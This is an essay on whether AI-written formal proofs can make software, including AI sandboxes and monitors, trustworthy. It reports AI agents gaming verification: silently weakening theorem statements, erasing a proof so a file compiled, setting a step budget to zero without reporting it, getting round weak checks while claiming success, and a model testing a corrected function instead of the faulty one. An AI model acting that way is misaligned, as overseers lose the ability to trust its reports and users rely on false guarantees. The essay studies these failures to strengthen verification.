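# Whether AI-written proofs and automated code review can remove human code as a safety bottleneck

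## Background: code, specifications, proofs and proof checkers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement for every input the requirement covers. Researchers were using computers to help with these proofs by the early 1970s, but the work took so much skilled labour that it remained a specialty. Since 2024, large language models have become able to write many of these proofs and to search existing code for vulnerabilities. Both abilities matter for safety because nearly every safety measure runs on software, and software written by people has bugs.

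### Why safety measures rest on ordinary code

Code enforces access controls, the rules about who may open a file or an account, by comparing a user's identity with a list. If the comparison is wrong, an attacker can get in. Similarly, an encryption program can leak the secret key even if the mathematics it implements is sound. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on which software would be worth proving correct, gives both examples and adds hypervisors, the programs that keep several virtual machines apart on one physical computer. It also attributes about 70% of all security vulnerabilities to memory safety bugs, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not.

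The kernel is the part of the operating system that runs with full control over the hardware. A fault in it can undo every protection built on top of it, so a computer can be no more secure than its kernel, as *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) points out.

Precautions around AI systems also depend on software. A developer who wants to know whether a model would attack other computers tests it in a sandbox, a closed-off environment made of virtual machines, network filters and permission settings. A monitor that watches a model's actions and blocks the dangerous ones is also a program. It works only if it receives an accurate record of those actions and the model cannot switch it off. A bug in the hypervisor that runs the virtual machines, the network filter or the logging code can defeat these precautions, however carefully their designers thought about the model.

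### What testing, fuzzing, review and proof can establish

Testing runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, which can establish that the program works on those inputs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) repeats the old observation that tests can reveal bugs but typically can't show that there are none, because there are too many cases to try. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2<sup>64</sup> possible inputs, and a machine running a billion tests a second would need almost 600 years to try them all.

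Fuzzing automates the choice of test inputs by generating very many of them to provoke failures. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026), for example, reports running 64 million generated inputs to test a single component for the Linux kernel. Fuzzing is good at finding crashes but has more trouble with logic bugs, in which a program breaks an intended rule, often without crashing. To detect these, the tool needs some way to recognise a wrong answer. If 64 million inputs reveal no failures, that is evidence that the next input won't cause one, but it doesn't guarantee it.

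In code review a person, or now a language model, reads the code and reasons about it. A good reviewer can notice a missing permission check that no test exercises. But the result depends on the reviewer's attention, and an approval gives others nothing they can check mechanically. Wayne's *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* describes Cleanroom, a method built on extensive documentation and review that, when done properly, brings software below one bug per thousand lines. At that rate, a system the size of Linux, about 40 million lines, could still have tens of thousands of bugs.

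Formal verification covers all inputs at once by reasoning about the code instead of running it. The seL4 project, which produced a small operating-system kernel with a proof of correctness, allows a rare comparison between verification and ordinary use and testing on the same code. Student projects and an effort to move the kernel to another type of processor had turned up 16 defects in the C code, and verification then uncovered another 144. Many of the bugs were simple typing errors and misreadings, though they were often serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole. Because the first 16 did not come from a determined fuzzing campaign, we can infer little from the ratio about what such a campaign would have found.

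Wayne doubts that most software needs this much rigour, because getting to 99% correct takes far less work than getting to 100%. That argument is persuasive for programs whose users run into bugs by accident, but less so for security software, where attackers look for the remaining 1%. Partial verification is a middle course, which proves only some properties, such as that a program never crashes or never writes outside its own memory.

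### A sorting function with a bad specification

A specification is the precise statement of what a program must do or must never do, and a proof is only ever a proof about that statement. Take a function that sorts a list of numbers. "Sorted" alone is too vague to prove anything about, so Wayne offers a definition: for any two positions *i* and *j* in the list,

if *i* < *j*, then output[*i*] ≤ output[*j*].

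Suppose a programmer's whole specification is that no two elements of the output list are out of order. A function that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no pairs to be out of order. A function that always returns [0, 0, 0] satisfies it too. A proof checker would be right to accept a proof for either function, since both meet the specification as written.

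A second clause fixes this by requiring the output to contain the same elements as the input. The clause has to account for duplicates, because a function that turns [3, 3, 5] into [3, 5] keeps every value but loses an item. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026), a proof about a sorting algorithm, therefore requires each value to occur equally often in both lists, which makes one list a permutation of the other. Princeton University's *Insertion Sort*, a textbook chapter on verified algorithms, defines a correct sorting function as one whose output, for every input, is a permutation of the input and is in order. Neither requirement limits running time, so a function can meet both however slowly it runs.

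The empty-list trick has happened in practice. Bursuc and colleagues gave language models thousands of specifications and asked for code with a proof. One specification was meant to describe sorting a list and removing duplicates. It required that a value be in the output exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the output. An empty output meets this condition because both halves of the "exactly when" are then false for every value. A model returned the empty list, with a valid proof. The task file also contained a worked example with the expected output, and running it once would have exposed the problem, so programs with proofs are still worth testing. The team inspected a small random sample of the successful solutions by hand and found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from a different language.

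No further proof can close this gap completely. The Princeton chapter warns students that they can prove a program meets its specification but cannot prove that the specification is the right one. As a precaution, it defines "in order" in two different ways and proves the definitions equivalent. This would catch a mistake in one definition but not a missing permutation clause, because the empty list satisfies both definitions.

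### From code and specification to a checked proof

Once the code and the specification exist, the next step is to break the claim "this code meets this specification" into proof obligations, the statements that someone must prove before the program counts as verified. Insertion sort, the algorithm in the Princeton chapter, sets the first number aside, sorts the rest, and inserts the first number where it belongs. The insertion step has two obligations. Inserting a number into an ordered list must give an ordered list, and it must add that number without losing or duplicating any other. The correctness of the whole sort then follows by induction, because the function handles the empty list correctly, and if it handles every list of *n* numbers correctly, one more insertion gives the right result for *n* + 1.

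Real programs produce far more obligations. For every use of a memory address in the seL4 code, the team's tools generated an obligation to show that the address is valid. Most of these were easy to prove. The harder work was proving invariants, which are conditions that a program is supposed to keep true throughout its run. For example, one seL4 invariant requires every backward link to point to the correct item in lists whose items link forwards and backwards. Any kernel code that writes to memory could break such a list, so the proof has to show that none of it does. About 80% of the properties in the seL4 proof concerned preserving invariants.

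Someone must then find a proof for each obligation. People usually do this in a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, which is software for writing proofs and checking them by machine. Other tools, such as Dafny and Verus, pass the obligations to an automatic solver. In a proof assistant, a program called the proof checker accepts or rejects the finished proof, whatever its source, by testing whether each step follows from the rules of logic. The core of this checker is called the "kernel", and is unrelated to an operating system's kernel.

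The code and the proof can both come from an untrusted source. Finding a proof may take months, but checking one is routine, and a bad proof fails at the step that does not follow, no matter who wrote it. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) writes that if a language model hallucinates nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. Most of the proof assistant itself can be untrusted for the same reason. Lean's proof-building software and its mathematical library run to millions of lines, any of which may contain bugs, so *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) treats all of it as untrusted and relies only on the small kernel.

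Users can load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the Linux kernel, which first runs an automatic safety check on them. The check is cautious and rejects some safe programs. Cai and colleagues describe one that writes two blocks of data into an 800-byte buffer. The first block takes up *n* bytes and the second at most the remaining 800 − *n*, so the data can never run past byte 800. But the check tracks the start and length of the second block separately, each as a value between 0 and 800. Added together, these could reach 1,600, so the check rejects the program. Two research projects have extended Linux so that a user can supply a proof in such cases. For this program, the proof takes 33 steps and 852 bytes. If the proof checker inside the kernel works, nobody has to trust the user or the solver that found the proof. In one of the two projects, Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in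 a proof checker of about 5,000 lines. Some were soundness bugs, which let a checker accept a proof of something false, so a forged proof could get through.

So both the checker and the specification have to be trustworthy. The specification is easy to overlook when a language model does the work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an enthusiastic account of proving a compiler correct with a coding agent (a language model that uses tools to write, run and revise code over many steps), warns that models sometimes silently weaken the statement they are supposed to prove. Bursuc and colleagues stopped models from replacing a requirement with "true" and rejected solutions containing "sorry", the word that marks an unfinished proof in Lean. A proof can also pass the checker by assuming an unjustified extra axiom, so *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*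 (2026), which leaves all review of its proofs to the Lean kernel, audits the axioms behind each theorem and permits only the three standard ones. Anyone who relies on a proof from an untrusted source needs checks like these and a specification settled independently of that source.

### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base is everything the proof does not cover that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. For a purely mathematical statement, it can be very small. *From Finite Enumeration to Universal Proof* (2026), on cryptographic hardware design, replaces an earlier result that depended on two automatic solvers, each with hundreds of thousands of lines of unverified code. The paper's core theorems depend on the Lean kernel instead.

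Whether a program runs correctly on a real machine also depends on things its proof does not cover. Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, was correct. They assumed the same of 600 lines of assembly code, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, the management of the processor's caches, and the hardware. "Verification can never be absolute," they write. They also concede that an error in the specification would reappear in the verified kernel, but argue that people have a better chance of spotting it in the specification, which deals in simpler concepts than the C code and is a third of its size when both use the same notation.

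Keeping the trusted computing base small can shape a system's whole design. The seL4 team first wrote its kernel in Haskell, a language well suited to proof, and then rewrote it by hand in C. A compiled Haskell program relies on a runtime, support code that handles tasks such as memory allocation while the program runs. The team chose C partly because this runtime was much bigger than the kernel and would have been hard to verify.

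Cai and colleagues went on to build a replacement for the faulty Linux checker and proved it correct in Lean. They list what their guarantee still depends on:

- the part of Linux that works out which statement needs a proof;
- their mathematical models of computer arithmetic, of the C language and of the Linux functions that the checker calls;
- the tool that prints the verified program as C code;
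- the C compiler.

By the definition above, the list should also include the Lean kernel, which accepted the proofs, and the processor. Verifying a component can remove it from such a list. CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that it translates correctly, exists for that purpose, and its proof has its own specification and checker.

### What the proof of seL4 cost

The seL4 kernel consists of about 8,700 lines of C. Its proof, completed in 2009, had 200,000 lines of Isabelle and took about 20 person-years, of which 9 went into general tools and libraries and 11 into seL4 itself. Designing and writing the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years. (Some sources give a figure of 25 person-years, which *Proof Statistics*, by the seL4 group Trustworthy Systems, uses for the whole project, including design and documentation.) Kleppmann calculates that each line of code required 23 lines of proof and half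 a person-day of work. The seL4 team expected the proof for a second, similar kernel to take only about 6 person-years, since the tools now existed.

Changes to the code also took a lot of work. When the team added a faster way for programs to reply to each other's messages, they changed less than 5% of the code. But this broke invariants that other parts of the proof relied on, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. The team still kept the proof up to date as the kernel evolved, which Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) called unique for a formal proof of this scale. By 2015 the proof files had grown to around 500,000 lines.

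Verifying larger systems looked infeasible. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates, from data it describes as limited, that proof effort grows with the square of the amount of code. Linux is some 4,000 times the size of seL4, so by that rule its proof would take 16 million times as much work. The rule may well not hold for systems so much larger than those in the data, but even if effort grew only in proportion to size, the proof would take tens of thousands of person-years. Kleppmann argues that for most software, bugs were expected to cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, partly because users, not developers, bear much of the cost of bugs. He predicts that AI will reverse this balance.

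## The argument that proofs can replace trust in human code, and the objection that trust only moves

Kleppmann's prediction about cost is one step in a larger argument, which he published in December 2025. Leonardo de Moura, in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (February 2026), argues along the same lines. De Moura created Lean and wants people to use it, but most of his reasoning would apply to any proof assistant with a small kernel. The argument runs:

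1. Language models are making proofs of correctness cheap enough for ordinary software.
2. A proof checker rejects a bad proof, whoever or whatever wrote it.
3. If the checker accepts a proof, the code meets its specification for every input the specification covers.
4. So people can rely on the code without reading either the code or the proof.

Kleppmann expects programmers to stop looking at AI-written code once it comes with a proof, just as they don't look at the machine code a compiler produces.

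De Moura worries more about code without proofs. Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, survived two years of code review, and AI now produces code much faster than people can review it. Testing may not make up for the missing review. Anthropic's coding agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000, and according to de Moura it hard-codes values to pass its tests. He argues that a system under enough pressure can learn to pass any fixed set of tests without being correct, whereas "a proof cannot be gamed". That claim is too strong, because the model that returned an empty list instead of a sorted one had a valid proof that it met a specification that allowed empty lists.

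### How cheap the proofs are

De Moura's main evidence is an experiment by Kim Morrison, his colleague at the organisation that develops Lean. An AI agent running Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose language model, rewrote the widely used compression library zlib in Lean with little human guidance. The new version passed zlib's existing tests. The agent then proved that, at every compression level and for any data smaller than one gibibyte,

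decompress(compress(*data*)) = *data*.

De Moura writes that this "was not expected to be possible yet", though he adds that zlib is simpler than a database or a distributed system. A compressor and a decompressor that both return their input unchanged would satisfy the theorem, so the tests are needed to show that the program produces the zlib format. The theorem also covers only data that came out of the compressor, while an attacker would send the decompressor malformed data.

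Other evidence is less encouraging. In slides for a June talk, the developers of Lean (2026) concede that generating proof obligations inside proof assistants "has not scaled so far", in Lean or in Rocq. Cade Metz of The New York Times reports that training AI to verify code is significantly harder than training it to prove theorems, because software is messier than mathematics. Several companies are trying anyway, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the startups Axiom, Logical Intelligence and &Truth. They hope to do in hours or days what takes human experts years.

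The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving predicted in 2026 that proofs for the C compilers clang and gcc, and for the memory safety of Linux, would arrive by the end of 2027. Memory safety is a sensible target because the requirement is nearly the same for every program, so nobody has to write down everything Linux should do. But Linux is huge and changes constantly. The networking maintainers alone handled 648 patches in one branch for version 7.3, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* (2026). Any of these could break a proof, and at seL4 repairing the proof after one change took about a person-year. AI would therefore have to greatly reduce the work of repairing proofs as well as writing them. In February, de Moura asked whether AI could prove the correctness of Anthropic's new compiler, which is far smaller than gcc or clang, and answered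 "Not yet".

### Where the trust goes

Critics answer that even if proofs become easy to produce, people will only have shifted their trust from programmers to other things. The specification may be wrong, the checker may be faulty, the proof may leave out something the program depends on, or the AI's work may be careless or deceptive.

Kleppmann agrees that once proofs are automatic, the challenge moves to specifying what one wants, but he considers this much easier than writing the proof by hand. He expects AI to help by translating between formal and natural language, and calls the danger of losing something in translation "a manageable risk". In the sample that Bursuc and colleagues inspected, about a quarter of the specifications were too weak or poorly translated, which suggests that managing this risk will take considerable work.

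De Moura suggests a shortcut in which a person and an AI write a slow, simple program that is obviously correct, and the AI then writes a fast version and proves that the two always give the same result. This suits tasks such as compression and sorting, where a simple program can define the right answer. It helps less with a voting system or an AI safety monitor, where, as de Moura points out, people may disagree about what "correct" means.

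In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained the popular software-testing library Hypothesis, distinguishes four levels, from most to least abstract: properties that should always or never hold, the specification, the implementation and reality. A proof that code meets its specification closes only the gap between the middle two. Someone still has to show that the specification secures the right properties and that the real machine behaves like the code.

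De Millo, Lipton and Perlis raised similar doubts about verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other people read the proof, discuss it and use the result, and that proofs about programs are too long and dull to ever get this attention. AI makes the problem worse, since hardly anyone will read hundreds of thousands of lines of machine-written proof, but the lack of readers matters less when a machine checks each step. People still need to read the specification, because no checker can judge it. In *Social processes, program verification and all that* (2009), Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan agree that proof is a social activity but see no conflict with formal verification.

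De Millo and colleagues also doubted that proofs about small algorithms would ever add up to proofs about large systems. De Moura argues that they will, because if each component has a proof against a shared specification, the whole is correct by construction. That follows only if the shared specification includes everything the components need from one another. For instance, a sorting specification that leaves out running time doesn't guarantee a result within a millisecond to a component that needs one.

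Another worry is that the checker itself may be faulty. Kleppmann describes it as a small amount of code that is itself verified, which makes it "virtually impossible" to sneak a bad proof past it. The 13 bugs in the Linux checker showed that not every checker fits this description. An honest user may never come across a soundness bug, but an AI agent that earns rewards for accepted proofs has a reason to find one. *Can You Hear the Shape of a Lean Soundness Bug* (2026) argues that if AI safety is to depend on formal methods, the tools must be robust against the agents they are supposed to hold back. An agent may even be able to cheat without a fault in the logic, because Lean can run code while it processes a file, and a malicious file could tamper with the copy of Lean on the user's disk. Running Lean in a sandbox and checking the finished proof again on a separate machine would guard against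 this.

A correct proof from a sound checker can still fail to protect the user if something outside the proof goes wrong. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a way to corrupt a C compiler:

1. The attacker changes the compiler so that it adds a back door whenever it compiles the program that handles logins.
2. A further change makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles a new copy of itself.
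3. The attacker compiles this version, installs it, and restores the original source code of the compiler.

From then on, the login program has a back door that doesn't appear in any source code, so a proof about that source code would still be valid. This is a problem for Kleppmann's comparison, because the attack is in the machine code, which programmers never look at. Thompson suggested that trusting the people who wrote the software may be more important than trusting any statement about the software.

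The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but that no deduction can guarantee what a program running on a machine will do, because that is a physical process. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable method was "not even a theoretical possibility". A group of verification researchers protested in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, that he had misrepresented their goal and that they had never sought an absolute guarantee. The seL4 team's remark that verification can never be absolute supports them. Fetzer's distinction is sound, but it only rules out certainty, and a method can prevent most failures even if it falls well short of certainty.

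Finally, the AI that writes the proof may take shortcuts. Asked to verify complicated code, a model can write a simpler version and prove that version correct instead, even though the bugs were in the parts it simplified. Similarly, users gave an early version of Google's Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting function and asked for a test. Gemini corrected the function, ran the test on the corrected version and reported that it had passed. This may have been carelessness, but a dishonest model could do the same on purpose. De Moura proposes keeping verification separate from the AI that writes the code, with tools that no single vendor controls. This helps only if somebody also confirms that the proof applies to the program people will run.

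### How moving trust can shrink it

None of these objections shows that the total amount of trust required stays the same. A kernel of a few thousand lines can check proofs about any number of programs, so experts can examine it much more closely than they could each program. De Moura also recommends checking the same proofs with independent versions of the kernel, written in different languages, so that a forged proof would have to pass every version's check.

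In his PhD dissertation, David A. Wheeler uses the same idea to counter Thompson's attack. A tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the output should match it bit for bit. An attacker could escape detection only by corrupting both compilers in compatible ways.

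De Moura reports that researchers at the National University of Singapore were verifying Rabia, a protocol that lets several computers agree on a result, when they found an inconsistency in an earlier formal verification of the protocol. Two other tools had missed it. The case supports both sides, since a published verification contained an error and a further attempt at proof exposed it.

Probability makes the comparison more exact. Suppose that a checker has accepted a proof about a program. If the specification captures what people want, the checker is sound, and the runtime, hardware and configuration all behave as the proof assumes, then the program will do what people want. So if it fails, at least one of those five things must have been at fault. The chance that at least one of several things is at fault can't be greater than the sum of their separate chances:

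P(failure) ≤ P(specification) + P(checker) + P(runtime) + P(hardware) + P(configuration).

Each term on the right is the chance that the part it names is at fault, and the runtime term includes the compiler. The bound holds even if the faults are not independent. Without a proof, the sum has no term for the checker, but it needs one for bugs in the code itself, and that term is usually large.

The numbers in this table are invented and serve only to show how the sum works.

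| Source of failure | No proof | With a proof | With a proof from an AI that exploits faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Specification, or a misunderstood requirement | 2% | 2% | 6% |
| Checker | 0% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Runtime | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Hardware | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Configuration | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| **Upper bound on failure** | **26.5%** | **6.6%** | **12.5%** |

In this example, the proof lowers the bound from 26.5% to 6.6%. A perfect checker would lower it only to 6.5%, and making the proof easier to produce wouldn't lower it at all. The remaining 6.5% comes from the other terms, and the best way to reduce it is to work on configuration, the largest of them. The true chance of failure may be below the bound because several faults can occur together, but the chance that some part is at fault can't be less than the largest term, 3%.

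A dishonest AI doesn't need its own row because it can only do damage through parts already in the sum. In the last column, it weakens specifications and looks for holes in the checker, so those two terms rise. The bound is still less than half of what it was without a proof, though less favourable numbers could reverse this.

The sum also covers only one program at a time. If thousands of programs rely on the same checker, a soundness bug in it could invalidate all their guarantees at once, whereas bugs in separately written code would tend to appear in different places. Sharing a small kernel justifies examining it very closely, but also makes any remaining mistake more harmful.

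### The code around an AI model and the model itself

An AI system combines ordinary code with a learned model, and proofs can do very different things for each. The code includes the sandbox, the permission settings and the software that records the model's actions. The learned model consists largely of weights, billions of numbers that training produces without anyone choosing each one to meet a specification.

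Engineers can verify a sandbox without understanding the model's weights. The proof can treat the model's output as arbitrary input and show that the sandbox never opens a forbidden network connection, whatever that output is. Such a result would hold even for a hostile model, as long as the hardware and the rest of the trusted computing base work. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes this kind of protection against the theft of AI models by nation states. Its data centres would combine formal methods, strict separation between parts of the system, and data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. RAND maintains that proven technologies are enough to build these data centres today.

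Proving something useful about the model itself is much harder. Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. A proof that simplifies the arithmetic by treating the weights as exact real numbers may not apply to the model that actually runs, because computers store the weights as floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. It is easy to prove that a model's output probabilities lie between 0 and 1, but the safety property "never helps anyone cause harm" has no comparable mathematical definition.

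*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes to avoid this problem with three components: a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification in that model. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this has only "moved it around a bit", because someone must now show that the world model is accurate enough. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) likens the approach to the simulations that structural engineers use for buildings and bridges, but finds that the approach promises far more than those simulations do. Dickson expects guarantees about, at best, rough approximations of an AI system's behavior in the physical world, and only over short periods.

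Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, answered in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be formally verified. Elsewhere he has agreed that verifying the weights of today's large models is unlikely to be practical. He wants a gatekeeper instead, a program between the AI and the world that allows an action only if it comes with a valid proof that the action meets a specification.

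The two sides are closest on an example about DNA. Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark had proposed safety proofs for the machines that synthesise it. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that a DNA sequence is harmless to humans, which would require knowledge that biologists are nowhere near having. Omohundro replied that they had meant something simpler, in which a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and the proof would show that the machine makes nothing else. This is a realistic target because the proof is only about ordinary code and the device it controls. The board would still have to judge which sequences are harmless, and if it approved a dangerous one, the machine would make it and the proof would still be valid.

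ARIA, a British government research agency, is funding both long-term bets on the foundations of AI-enabled formal methods and the application of existing tools to real problems, according to its *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis*. In June 2026, ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* offered £20 million to teams that would test whether these methods can secure critical software at industrial scale.

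Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to build verified software, but denies that it can replace work on the safety of AI models. For many tasks, he argues, learned models will continue to outperform software with explicit rules, so people will keep using them. Restricting a model to answering questions offers little protection, because a user can repeatedly ask it for the best next action and have a program carry it out. A verified sandbox could stop such a system from opening a forbidden connection, but not from giving bad advice through a channel the specification allows.

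## Security software written and proved by coding agents

Security software is a good test of AI-written proofs because published standards lay down what it must do, and a small mistake can expose everything it protects. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, describes a collection of security programs that coding agents wrote and verified under his supervision at secunet, a German security company. It includes:

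- algorithms for encryption, key exchange and digital signatures, some of which should withstand quantum computers;
- TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects web connections;
- IKEv2, which sets up keys for virtual private networks;
- SSH, for logging in to remote computers;
- a certificate authority, which handles the X.509 certificates that websites use to prove their identity;
- a client for the Matrix messaging network.

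The agents wrote these programs in SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language that suits formal proof. A tool called GNATprove turns SPARK code into proof obligations and passes them to automatic solvers.

### How the agent and the prover worked together

Philipp treats the agent as an unreliable author whose work other tools must check. Each component went through the same loop:

1. The agent reads the standard, or a description in ordinary language, and writes tests.
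2. It writes contracts, which set out what each function requires of its inputs and guarantees about its result.
3. It writes the code, along with the loop invariants and other annotations that the prover needs.
4. It compiles the code, runs the tests and runs GNATprove, which reports every obligation it can't prove, often with an example of values that break it.
5. It works out why each proof failed. The code may have a real bug, a contract or invariant may be too weak, or the solvers may not be strong enough.
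6. It tries the cheapest repair first, such as giving a variable a narrower range, and goes back to step 4. It allows the solvers more resources only when these repairs run out.

The agent followed a file of instructions on writing provable SPARK code and added what it had learned to the file after each project. The solvers could not prove two obligations, so the agent proved them in Isabelle. One concerned the position of bytes in ML-KEM, a key-exchange method designed to resist quantum computers, and the other concerned a rearrangement of bits in the encryption standard AES.

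Philipp gave strategic hints and chose among the agents' proposals, but wrote none of their code, contracts or proofs. He started with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and later switched to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money, and noticed no change in quality. The agents completed every component he asked for. He abandoned only one attempt, a brief experiment in which an agent tried to prove P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science, within hours, and had no tool for checking whether it was making progress.

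### What the proofs covered

GNATprove proved all 49,280 obligations for 77,700 lines of code, not counting comments and blank lines. These totals include a human-written hash map, a structure for storing and looking up data. The agents' code accounts for about 75,900 of the lines and 44,241 of the obligations.

The proofs come in two main strengths. The weaker kind shows that the code is free of run-time errors, meaning it never overflows a number, reads or writes outside an array, or uses a variable before it has a value. The stronger kind shows functional correctness, meaning the code always gives the result its specification requires. An encryption function that returned every message unencrypted could be free of run-time errors, but it would not be functionally correct.

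| Component | What GNATprove proved | What else checked it |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-2, SHA-3, AES and X25519 | Functional correctness | Published test answers |
| ML-KEM, ML-DSA, FrodoKEM, XMSS and LMS, which should resist quantum computers | No run-time errors | Published test answers |
| TLS 1.3 and the Matrix client | No run-time errors | Published test answers; connections to OpenSSL and matrix.org |
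| IKEv2 | No run-time errors | Connections to strongSwan |
| SSH | No run-time errors | Connections to OpenSSH |
| Certificate authority | Functional correctness for reading certificates and web requests; no run-time errors for code that handles signatures | Unit tests; use over TLS |
| Hash map (written by a person) | Functional correctness | Unit tests |

Philipp reached functional correctness mainly for algorithms whose mathematics was simple enough to model. None of the protocols has a proof that it follows its standard or that it keeps messages secret. For the LMS signature scheme, GNATprove also proved that a signature made with a new key passes verification, but a verifier that accepted every signature, including forgeries, would satisfy that theorem too.

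Even the weaker proofs are useful in code that attackers can reach. Heartbleed, for example, was a run-time error in which OpenSSL read past the end of a block of memory and sent the contents to whoever had asked. A proof that the code never reads outside its arrays would have ruled it out. The number of proof obligations is a poor guide to how much of the collection has been proved to do the right thing, because about 70% of them belong to the cryptographic library, which mixes both kinds of proof.

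### Defects that got past the prover

FrodoKEM, another method of exchanging keys, comes in several sizes. The agent's code always packed two bits of the message into each number, which is right for the smallest size but wrong for the larger ones. The code had no run-time errors, so GNATprove found none. Known-answer tests, which compare a program's output with published correct answers, also passed for the smallest size, and only the tests for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

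In SSH, the two computers agree on a secret and then calculate several keys from it. The standard requires

key = HASH(*K*, *H*, *X*, session ID),

where *K* is the shared secret, *H* is a fingerprint of the opening exchange and *X* is a letter that identifies the key. The agent swapped *H* and *X*. Every proof went through, because nobody had specified the order. The opening exchange with OpenSSH, a widely used SSH program, also appeared to work, since that stage doesn't use the keys. Then the first encrypted packet came out as nonsense. Two copies of the agent's program would have calculated the same wrong keys and understood each other perfectly, so it took an interoperability test, a connection to software that other people had written, to reveal the fault.

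This kind of proof doesn't cover some properties. An encryption program can always give the right answer and still leak its key through small differences in how long it takes. GNATprove doesn't analyze timing, so Philipp required the agent's code to pass two timing tools, TIMECOP and dudect. He applied them to AES, ML-KEM and FrodoKEM, among others, but lists no timing test for the three signature schemes meant to resist quantum computers. Passing these tools is evidence that the code doesn't leak, but Philipp doesn't call it a proof.

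The agent also tried to get round weak checks and reported success, and it took human review to catch this.

Philipp argues that standards bodies could prevent mistakes like the first two by publishing formal specifications alongside their prose. The swapped fields in SSH would then have caused a proof to fail. He also suggests having several agents write the same program independently, because an agent that writes both the code and the tests can make the same mistake in both. He did not separately audit the tests his agents wrote, so the published answers and the connections to other people's software are especially important.

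These results also depend on a larger checker than the one Kleppmann and de Moura have in mind. Anyone who relies on the programs has to trust GNATprove, its solvers and an unverified compiler. A small kernel checked the reasoning step by step only in the few Isabelle proofs.

### A compiler proof in four days

Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, tried a coding agent on a proof that the kernel of Rocq would check. CertiCoq is a compiler for programs written in Rocq's own language, and researchers had already verified much of it. One of its unverified steps rewrites a program so that every intermediate result has a name. For example, it turns

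*f*(*g*(*x*)) into "let *y* = *g*(*x*) in *f*(*y*)".

The theorem to prove was that whenever the original program finishes with some value, the rewritten program finishes with a matching one.

Experts had spent several months proving a related step of the compiler correct by hand. Paraskevopoulou had also started proving this step but gave up because the proof was too complex and took too long. She first asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, to complete her abandoned proof of about 1,200 lines. It made some progress, then got stuck. She then started over and told the agent to adapt the finished proof of the related step, which succeeded. The new proof has 7,783 lines, against 5,294 for the proof it adapted, and took about 96 hours. The agent was active for about 63 of those hours and ran the compiler or proof checker 872 times.

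Paraskevopoulou gave the agent 114 prompts. After the first, it worked alone for over four hours, and many of the others told it to continue or named the next statement to prove. At a few difficult points, she supplied the mathematical idea in ordinary language. For example, when the agent had trouble with programs in which the same variable appears twice in a list, she suggested proving that both appearances must have the same value. She also corrected two commands near the end of one file by hand, so the claim that the proof needed no human proof writing is very nearly true.

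Her review mattered most where the agent changed what it was proving. Its first version of the main theorem left out the code that would run after the translated part, so it could not be used to build proofs for larger programs. She noticed this and the agent corrected it. Another time, she had to tell the agent that a file had compiled without errors because the agent had erased the proof.

The most serious case concerned the requirement that a compiler not turn a program that runs forever into one that stops. The usual proof gives each program a budget of steps and shows that if the original program uses up its budget, the translated program uses up a budget at least as large. That argument fails here because the translation can make programs shorter. One small example takes three steps before translation and two after it. The agent deleted the requirement that the second budget be at least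 as large and then chose a budget of zero, without reporting the problem. Any program uses up a budget of zero, so the new statement was useless but true, and Rocq could accept its proof.

The change became apparent when the agent reached the final theorem, which needed the original statement. If no later theorem had depended on that statement, only a careful reader would have noticed. The agent then produced a correct counterexample to the usual argument, and the published theorem covers only programs that finish. Paraskevopoulou concludes that people must still review both the statements and the proofs.

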